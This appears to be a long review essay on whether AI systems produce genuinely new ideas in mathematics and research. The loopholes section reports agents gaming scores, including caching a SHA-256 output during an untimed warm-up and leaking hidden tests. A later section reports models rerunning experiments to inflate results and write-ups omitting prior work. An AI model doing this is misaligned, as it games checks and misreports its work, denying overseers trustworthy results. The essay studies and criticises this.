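More than three decades of work after 1990 lowered the bound by about 0.004, and OpenAI's proofs then lowered it by 0.12. Ignoring constant factors, the second reduction cuts the number of operations for matrices with 10,000 rows from about 3 billion to 1 billion.

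The obstacle dates back to the laser method. Strassen started with a calculation that takes little computation and contains many small matrix multiplications. Joining them into one large multiplication would have given a much better bound. But the small multiplications share outputs, and the same index serves as a row number in one and a column number in another, so Strassen had to discard part of the structure to separate them.

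Li identifies the central new idea as an "untwisting lemma", which shows that the pieces can be joined after all when the calculation is repeated many times. The argument has four steps:

1. Combine the original calculation with an auxiliary one, the multiplication of polynomials with all powers above a limit dropped.
2. Apply a version of Strassen's 1987 method to the combination, which joins the pieces.
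3. Cancel the auxiliary calculation, which leaves an unwanted factor of 2.
4. Apply the whole argument to r copies at once. The unwanted factor per copy is then 2^(1/r), which is 1.007 for 100 copies and approaches 1 as r grows.

Applying the lemma once to the calculation that Strassen studied in 1987 lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which is already better than the best published result. The final proof applies the same idea to ordinary polynomial multiplication, which needs unusually few multiplications. For example, multiplying a + bx by c + dx can be done with three multiplications instead of the obvious four.

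Most of the ingredients were therefore decades old. The new step was to bring in the auxiliary calculation and later cancel it. Researchers had proved that a broad class of methods based on Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation could never get below 2.3078. According to Li, that limit does not apply to the new argument, because the auxiliary calculation takes the argument outside the class they had analysed.

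Specialists agree that part of the method is new. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, also identify the treatment of pieces that share one part as the central step. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) credits the proof with "new ideas" and shows that no combination of its ingredients can give a better bound. In 2013 Cohn and Umans defined an apparently easier version of the problem, in which each product may carry any nonzero weight, and partly related its exponent to ω. Li also uses the lemma to show that the two exponents are equal.

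OpenAI's proof bounded the exponent through an abstract theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, but it did not supply a practical algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit construction. With it, people turned the AI's existence proof into a method that a computer could in principle run.

The lower bound, which OpenAI released on 24 November, was the greater surprise. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, and Li knew of no barrier to reaching 2 with polynomial multiplication. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Enough compression would make these networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the algorithm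 cannot exist. Previously known lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n².

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that an AI proof had already shown that none of these zeros lies more than 3/8 from the line.

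Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the organisations responsible for Lean announced the next day that the proof had passed their checks. The checks also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, which was necessary because a valid proof of a subtly different statement would not prove the hypothesis.

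Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's work on a counterpart of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method puts a tight limit on the number of different zeros a polynomial can have by forcing each zero to count many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each one counts ten times, because the polynomial vanishes there to order ten, at most 100 of them can be different.

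The difficulty is that repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge's idea was to combine two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found a similar situation in the real problem. The proof then imitates repeated zeros with theta lifts, known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using about √X lifts in a row to handle a sum over the numbers up to X, or about 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says this step is the one that would astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

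By this account, the strategy came from a person and its components were already known, but the model extended it to an extreme that an expert had not foreseen. One of the participants gave this account, and parts of his timeline paraphrase summaries that Claude wrote.

Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The evidence so far points towards new connections. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares five proofs written in Lean by sorting their files into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covers the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs.

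Zador is not a mathematician, and he generated the map automatically from file names and the names of results. A formal proof must also include any background results that Lean's library lacks, which may make the proof look broader. The measure somewhat supports the idea that the proof combines distant areas, but it cannot show which combinations are original.

No computer could try every possible argument as long as this proof, so the model had to narrow the search, largely by predicting which steps were promising. Zador compares the proof to the brute force that Deep Blue, a chess computer, used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which understates how selective the search had to be.

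Zador also writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell. Williams is more cautious, because the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. A proof can contain such ideas without founding a new field. Yates suggests that the proof may be the "Move 37" of mathematics. The comparison fits Claude's chain of lifts, an unexpected step that a strict test confirmed, although a single Go move is far easier to study than 17 million lines.

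Even the claim that the result was new to human history may need qualifying. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, a person reached the same result independently.

### Borrowed ideas and missing credit

The other proofs also mix borrowed and original ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys the 38 groups of papers with the most prominent problems, out of the 372 groups that OpenAI released on 6 October. An AI model read each group, picked out the main techniques in the proofs and searched for earlier versions. Xie's labels range from "new" to "incremental", and many proofs receive a mixed verdict. These labels are provisional, because the incomplete searches could easily have missed an earlier source.

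The proofs often applied an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting. One used a 2009 theorem about simple computer circuits to answer a question about the prime factors of neighbouring numbers. Xie labelled other devices new, including one from a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. He found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest human contributions. But some of the devices can be reused. Xie used a lemma from a proof about three-layer circuits to obtain a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers from three upwards.

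Mathematicians who know a particular problem well give similar accounts. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a limit on how often two players who share quantum entanglement can win many copies of a game at once. He wanted a stronger bound, which an OpenAI model proved in 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew "in some collective fashion". A month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it made little progress.

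In September, two teams using AI solved problems about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that departed radically from the usual methods. So humans may have taken the most original step, even though AI completed the proofs.

Using earlier ideas is normal in mathematics, provided that the author credits them. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof but found that it did not properly credit the human work on which it rests. Xie describes a particularly clear case, a paper on electrically charged gases that never mentions Cheverry and Ibrahim, although the published summary of the model's reasoning cites their work six times.

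Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not where its ideas came from. A search that keeps whatever passes this check isn't rewarded for citing sources, and a missing citation can make a borrowed idea look like a discovery. Judging whether a method is new therefore requires people who know the earlier work, and they take much longer than Lean does.

### Who chose the problems?

People had posed all five of these problems long before a model solved them. For AlphaEvolve, a person writes the scoring function, which defines both the problem and what counts as progress. A proof checker cannot make this choice, because it accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or important. Sutton's evaluation step therefore involves deciding both whether an idea works and whether it is worth having, and these systems mainly automate the first decision.

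The choice of what to look for can matter as much as technique. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model applied existing ideas from several areas and introduced no new technique, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. Mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, but most believed the conjecture was true. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematician Daniel Litt suggests the model was lucky to find a case that experts had tried and missed.

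Within a proof, a model does choose smaller problems, such as which lemma to attempt or which analogy to pursue. The chain of theta lifts came from such a choice. A lemma or analogy is useful if it helps prove the final theorem. Sutton wants systems that manage variation, evaluation and retention by themselves over long periods. Outside mathematics, games and programming, they would often have to do this without a target theorem or an exact test of success.

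## Do AI research agents produce new ideas or combine known ones?

A research agent proposes an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. Some studies use a program to score every attempt, while others rely on people or language models to judge whether an idea is new and whether it is good. Their results vary widely. Reviewers in one study rated AI ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, while another study counted only about 1% of agents' solutions as novel.

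### Tasks with an automatic score

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 36 tasks such as developing models, speeding up software and writing fast code for graphics cards. Each task began with a working but deliberately poor program, which the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve. An automatic check scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model attempted every task three times, and Li and colleagues examined the best of the three attempts, for a total of 252 solutions.

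Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted these solutions into eight categories. The largest, with 111 solutions (44%), consisted of several known techniques stacked on a standard approach. The researchers checked by hand every solution that the model had labelled novel, and kept the label only if the central idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task. Three solutions (1.2%) passed:

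- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares numbers without using any spare working bits.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how parts of the picture would move and then correcting the remaining errors.
- LongCat-2.0 found a small set of bits in a neural network's normalisation layers that acted as a bottleneck for the whole network.

None of the three introduced a new basic technique. Li and colleagues counted them as novel because they used familiar components in a way that standard approaches did not suggest. Boden would call this combinational creativity. Even this strict count therefore separates surprising combinations from routine ones, not new ideas from combinations of known ones, and someone has to judge which combinations are surprising.

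The count may be too low. The manual check could remove mistaken "novel" labels but not add ones the model had missed. Keeping only the best attempt also discarded any novel approach that scored worse than a conventional one. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only three cases, and the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 3.4%.

Bhushan and colleagues instead had GPT-5 rate solutions to ten machine-learning competitions on the 0-to-4 novelty scale described earlier. These included solutions by people whose results were good enough for a medal.

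| Solutions by | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B (same agent software) | 0.84 |
| Gold-level humans | 0.74 |
| Silver-level humans | 0.52 |
| Bronze-level humans | 0.29 |

GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as the gold-level humans, but only 17 of its 80 runs reached medal level. Among the humans, the better solutions were also the more novel ones, while the agents' novelty did not bring better results. Bhushan and colleagues examined 92 attempts that ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance. In 87% of them, the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median improvement was zero. In one run on recognising cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 reached an unusual approach on its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

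The human scores are probably lower than they would have been during the competitions. The medal-level solutions were made after each competition closed, when their creators could read everyone else's public work, and solutions that build on public work tend to resemble it. GPT-5's average of 1.42 out of 4 means only that its solutions differed moderately from human ones, so it does not contradict the 1.2% that Li and colleagues found with a much stricter test.

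A third measure is whether the result is new, regardless of the method. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes a community of agents that chose their own lines of work on 12 mathematical construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue, plus two further case studies. The agents obtained results new to the literature on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 balls for the 11-dimensional kissing problem, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593. A record reached by combining known techniques would count as new by this measure but not under the rubric that Li and colleagues used.

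### Loopholes in the scoring

Sixteen of the 252 solutions (6.3%) exploited weaknesses in the scoring, more than five times the number of novel solutions. GPT-5.5 produced half of these exploits. Li and colleagues conclude that when agents depart from standard techniques, they are more likely to find a loophole than a new approach.

One agent reused a loophole in a new task. In an experiment on learning from experience, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down lessons from an earlier task, including a trick it called "semantic mocking". It then had to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a short fingerprint. The agent calculated the fingerprint during an untimed warm-up, stored it, and returned the stored answer during the timed run. The model's best score rose by 0.62, although the function was no faster.

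Newer models have done similar things. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

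These cases show that a search can find policies its designers did not foresee. They are weaker evidence of invention, because others may already know what the designers overlooked. For decades, programmers have stored answers for later use, and the training data probably contains many examples. A loophole also lacks the value that Boden's definition of creativity requires, since it earns the reward without doing the job.

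But an exploit can involve an original idea. Li and colleagues gave each solution only one label, so an ingenious loophole could not also count as a novel approach. Agents find exploits and novel approaches through much the same search process, and the evaluator determines whether an unexpected policy is useful. Lean rejects an invalid proof however clever it is, while a test that leaks its answers rewards agents for finding the leak. Li and colleagues warn that optimising harder for the same scores may therefore produce more shortcuts and no better research.

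### Trying to match a human discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents could invent something as good as a recent human method. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics-card time and had to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one.

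On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and its share fell to 15% in a comparison at similar training times. Sol seems to have developed the method by copying earlier ones. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its technique as no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their methods. A reader who relied on the write-ups alone would have overestimated the gain and the novelty.

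Two newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle, and a poor score on this test does not show how good an agent's ideas were.

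Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a computing budget and the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers, but no scientific help. Experts rejected both of its papers because neither made real progress on its problem.

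Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but similar failures have been reported elsewhere. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of four attempts at autonomous research failed with a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. The recurring problems included a bias towards what was common in the training data and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failure.

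### Rating ideas before anyone tests them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared human and AI research ideas before anyone had tried them. Researchers in natural language processing and a language model each wrote proposals on the same set topics, and the organisers rewrote all of them in a uniform style. Then 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals fell into three groups of 49: human ideas, AI ideas, and AI ideas that a human expert had ranked. The experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

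In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out both AI and human ideas. Once reviewers could judge the results, their scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Some AI ideas may therefore have seemed novel because experts had passed over them as unlikely to work well.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with newer models. Reviewers compared proposals by AI agents with human papers from 2026 and rated the proposals lower on every measure of quality. The gap was 20 points for expected success but only 4 for presentation. The comparison favors the human papers, because their ideas had already survived testing. It was also only partly blind, since reviewers judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers.

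The same study separated proposals that resembled a human idea from those that did not. Both groups trailed the human papers by 11 points in overall rating. The gap on execution was 8 points for proposals that resembled a human idea and 15 for the others. Reviewers therefore rated the more unusual ideas no lower overall, but thought they would be harder to carry out well.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey, asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses in their own subjects. The researchers selected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited the scientists who wrote them. For each preprint, they extracted the central puzzle and the background, removed anything that revealed the scientists' own hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose new ones. The 6,749 scientists who took part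 each rated five AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Removing careless responses left 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The scientists rated only AI-generated hypotheses and knew it, so their ratings cannot show whether people or models have more novel ideas. In the survey, an increase in an idea's probability of being true raised a scientist's willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as an equal increase in its novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they considered these less novel. Even if a model produces unusual ideas, the people choosing among them may discard many.

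Bao and colleagues also found that older models without a separate reasoning stage tended to propose similar hypotheses, while reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as those of the preprint researchers, as far as the test could detect. However, all the models rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had made such a prediction, no model did. The absence of an expected effect can be an important discovery, and a search that never proposes it will miss it. The researchers had an advantage, because they may have already seen in preliminary results that the effect was missing.

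### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment in which agents also carried out their ideas. Maier (2026) summarises the paper in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over 12 weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments concerned small open language models.

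The researchers compared the agents' work with human research in two ways, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the method. In one comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without seeing who wrote them. The agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 points lower for novelty.

The other comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It included 125 agent studies and 166 papers accepted by major conferences.

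| | Agent studies | Accepted human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts". The table supports that description much better than a gap of 0.39 points does. But the human papers in the table had passed a conference's selection, and the agent studies had not. Reviewers favour papers that introduce something new, so accepted papers will introduce new concepts more often than human research in general.

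Suppose the conferences accepted a quarter of the papers they received. If no rejected paper introduced anything new, 22.5% of all submissions would have done so, close to the agents' 20%. If every rejected paper did, the share would be 97.5%. The true share is probably well above the minimum, since reviewers reject papers for many reasons besides lack of novelty, but the 70-point gap in the table likely overstates the difference between agents and typical researchers.

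The agents may also have had little reason to introduce new concepts. Most of their studies diagnosed a problem in a test setting the agents had built, without proposing a solution. When agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a general method or benchmark. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach instead of exploring, which is one possible cause of the narrow search.

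### Can anyone judge novelty reliably?

Many of these results depend on a language model's rating of how new an idea is. Bao and colleagues tested such ratings by having Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web rate hypotheses that the scientists in their survey had rated. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any question, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Nearly all the models' ratings were in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores.

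The researchers then checked whether each method could pick the hypothesis in a pair that the scientist considered more novel. Model ratings, unusual word combinations and several other standard measures all did about as well as chance. Models did slightly better when they compared two hypotheses directly, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question.

The model judges also seemed to favour AI ideas. On a nine-point scale for novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human authors' hypotheses 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. Scientists did not rate the human hypotheses, so the survey cannot show that this preference is mistaken. But if the Gemini models that rated the 936 agents' work had a similar preference, the 0.39-point gap in favour of human papers would understate the true difference. Maier also reports that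 all 21 configurations of judges that only read the text failed a simple check that used papers with scrambled words, which is another reason to doubt such judges.

Human judges disagree too. Bao and colleagues examined conference reviews and found that two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If each reviewer picks the better paper with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

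q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 61% when q is about 73%. A perfect judge would then agree with any one reviewer only 73% of the time. Bao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-14B on the scientists' preferences, and in biology it picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that a trained judge can get close to the limit set by human disagreement. Such a judge learns what a field currently prefers, so it may be poor at judging ideas that would change the field.

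Bhushan and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5 as the judge. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with human annotators' ratings on 300 attempts. But the question was easier, because the judge only had to decide whether an attempt differed from earlier ones in the same run, all of which it could read. Judging whether a hypothesis is new to biology requires knowing what biologists have already proposed. The check on GPT-5 also did not cover the comparison of agents' solutions with other people's, which produced the 1.42.

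Another common measure turns texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates the distance between them. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) used it in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* to study posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They caution that the distance also depends on topic, genre, length and a model's habits of phrasing. The style of a text can therefore make a routine idea look new or a new idea look routine.

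When novel solutions are rare, a judge can wrongly label more solutions novel than it correctly identifies. If 1% of solutions are novel, a judge that recognises 90% of them but also labels 5% of the others novel will label 5.9% of all solutions novel. This is why Li and colleagues checked such labels by hand, and why a small percentage from an unchecked judge means very little.

### When the answer may already be in the model

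A judge can also correctly recognize a good idea without knowing where it came from. GPT-6 Astra's use of SDPO is a clear example because Owen and Bye knew which paper to look for. But in open-ended research, nobody has a complete list of the papers and conversations that might have supplied an idea.

Researchers have tried several ways to account for what models saw in training. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, a large preprint site, because developers routinely train models on its papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) builds open research problems from 15 scientific papers, with help from scientists who wrote them. Eight of the papers appeared in 2024 or earlier, and the other seven were unpublished or only just accepted. A higher success rate on problems from the older papers would suggest that exposure helps, unless those problems were easier.

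*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from ARIA, a British agency that funds research, asks whether models can work out new rules or only simple consequences of what they have seen. According to *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge*, ARIA's agent, Albert, uses instruments to explore simulated worlds with simplified versions of concepts from physics, chemistry and biology. The worlds follow their own rules, so Albert cannot recall the answers from memory. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, Albert may still have learned general methods for finding rules.

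Training on human papers does not always bring an agent closer to human ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, four of the six models may have been trained on the 2026 papers. The other two, which could not have been, matched human ideas more often, at about 26% of the human level against 14% for the four. With only six models, the difference may have other causes. A model may also need a specific prompt to recall a particular paper. The prompt in the SDPO test was to improve one kind of training, which is a much stronger cue than a request for research ideas.

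### Claude's CRISPR-like enzyme system

A dispute in biology shows how hard it is to establish that an agent discovered something independently. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

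Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

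At least three explanations would account for the same finding. The agents may have found the system independently, as two groups of scientists sometimes do when they search the same data. Information from the Copenhagen team may have reached the agents or the people running them. Or Anthropic's biologists may have known from their own expertise where to look and pointed the agents there. Anthropic's reply is evidence against the second explanation but does not distinguish between the other two.

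The best evidence would be a full record of people's instructions and the agents' steps. Anthropic could also repeat the search with neutral instructions and a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first used Claude. If the agents found the system again, that would support the view that they discovered it independently. If they found it only when people told them which enzymes to examine, much of the credit would belong to those people.

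If the Copenhagen team found the system first, even a successful repeat would not make it historically new. But it would show that the agents could find the system without being told about it, which matters more for judging their ability to search. The discovery's value is a separate question and depends partly on what the enzymes do.

MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes a wider objection to Anthropic's announcement. AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, while critics say that scientific knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools. Evidence from Moltbook gives the objection some support. Lai and colleagues found that agents' posts there became less varied over several weeks, although a minority stayed novel. The owners of those agents tended to supply broad and distinctive material and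 to change it when the posts became repetitive. This suggests that an agent's novelty can reflect what its owner provides, but the study was observational and covered only social media posts, so it does not show how much people contribute to agents' scientific discoveries.

### How often do people have new ideas?

A low rate of new ideas is hard to interpret unless we know how often people have them on the same task. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, human authors predicted the absence of an expected effect in just 0.8% of papers. Without that baseline, a model that did so in 0.5% of papers might seem almost incapable of making such predictions. The models in the survey did fall short, but we can only tell this because their rates were all much lower than the human rate.

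Li and colleagues' 1.2% has no matching figure for skilled engineers. The agents would be on par with engineers who found a novel approach in about 1% of cases, but far behind engineers who did so in 10%. Each of the 36 tasks came with an expert's solution that could be scored with the same rubric, but 36 solutions are too few to settle the matter. Even if experts produced a novel approach 5% of the time, there would be a 16% chance of finding none among the 36.

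Several other studies do include people, but the comparisons are uneven.

| Study | Human comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bhushan and colleagues | Medal-level solutions | Their creators could read the public solutions first |
| Owen and Bye | One published method | It is a known success |
| The 936 agents | Accepted conference papers | Reviewers had already selected them |
| *IdeaTaste* | Papers from 2026 | Finished work against proposals |
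| Bao and colleagues | Authors' own hypotheses | Authors may have had early results |

Suppose 100 human teams had received the same task and computing time as the agents in Epoch AI's test, and only the best five had found something worth publishing. An agent as good as the average team would fall short of the published method, SDPO, and the test would make it look much worse than human researchers. The agents' failure to match SDPO would be little evidence of how they compare with a typical team, although their misleading write-ups would still be a problem.

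The 2024 study of research proposals came closest to a fair comparison of ideas, because people and a model wrote on the same topics and reviewers did not know who had written each proposal. It is also the study in which reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. The follow-up suggests that this lead disappears when the ideas are tested, so a fair trial of today's agents would have to give human teams the same problems, time and computing power, and have experts judge both sets of results after the experiments are finished.

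## Can a program leave the set of possibilities it was given?

The studies described so far measure how often agents find something new. Some critics argue that a program cannot find anything new, however long it searches, because it can only rearrange the possibilities its designers gave it. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger have developed this argument in several papers.

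Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: unpredictable or unprestatable?*, call a process "unprestatable" if even its possibilities cannot be known in advance. A die roll is unpredictable but not unprestatable, because anyone can list the six possible results beforehand. They accept that AI systems are unpredictable to some extent but deny that these systems are unprestatable. Their examples of unprestatable processes are the evolution of life and some human art.

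### The argument in five steps

The argument starts from affordances, the things that an object or place allows a particular agent to do. A step, for example, allows a person to climb. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) argue that a screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The number is indefinite partly because uses depend on what else exists; nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection.

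New things also make other new things possible, which Kauffman calls the "adjacent possible". *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of cooking, where the result of one recipe becomes an ingredient in another. Milk and flour paste make a sauce, which can be baked into a custard.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply this to AI. Their argument has roughly five steps:

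1. The uses of an object depend on an agent's goals, its abilities and its surroundings, so nobody can list them all in advance.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell anyone that its corners can crack coconuts.
3. A program works by deduction from a fixed stock of categories and operations. Its designers supply these directly, or indirectly through the training data and the measure of success. The program can combine them but cannot add to them.
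4. To notice that an unlisted property of an object matters, an agent needs goals of its own. Organisms have such goals because they must keep rebuilding themselves to stay alive. A program has no needs, so nothing matters to it.
5. A program therefore cannot find a new use unless that use was already implicit in what its designers supplied.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which allow a vast number of structures but connect only in set ways. Someone with tape and a blade can cut and join the bricks however they like, so nobody can list all the possible pieces.

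*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws the same contrast using terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", every problem is well defined, with a starting point, a goal and a set of possible steps. In a "large world", information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an agent must first work out what the problem is. Jaeger thinks all algorithms operate in small worlds, however much data they train on, and all organisms live in a large one.

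### Cracking a coconut in a simulation

Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if its designers told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable object against such a corner breaks the object, and that coconuts are breakable. They object that the program would then be deducing the answer from what it had been told.

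A program can discover that the corner of an engine block breaks a coconut without having a rule about breaking things on corners. Suppose a physics simulator contains 50 objects, including an engine block, each described only by its shape, weight and hardness. The program presses a coconut against 20 points on each object with a force of 2,000 newtons, and the shell breaks at a pressure of 20 newtons per square millimetre. A flat face of the engine block touches 1,000 square millimetres of shell, producing a pressure of 2 newtons per square millimetre. A corner touches only 50 square millimetres, so the pressure reaches 40 and the shell breaks. The program finds the corner within 1,000 trials, although its designers may never have thought of using an engine block on a coconut.

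By Roli and colleagues' standard, this is still not a new use, because it was implicit in the simulator's rules. But the use was also implicit in the physical laws that govern a real block and a real coconut. If that disqualifies the program's discovery, it seems to disqualify a person's too.

Kauffman and Roli avoid this conclusion by denying that physics implicitly contains the functions of living things. They argue that hearts exist because they help whole organisms survive, so an explanation must start from the organism, not its particles. In their view, people can explain a heart once it exists but could not have deduced it beforehand. *Emergence and Constraints* reads Kauffman's view as a claim about "strong" emergence, in which new properties depend on their parts but cannot be reduced to them. Philosophers disagree about whether strong emergence exists.

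The engine block is also a poor test for today's language models, because papers describing this use may be in their training data. A better test would need an object with a use nobody has written about.

### Does an endless list rule out a search?

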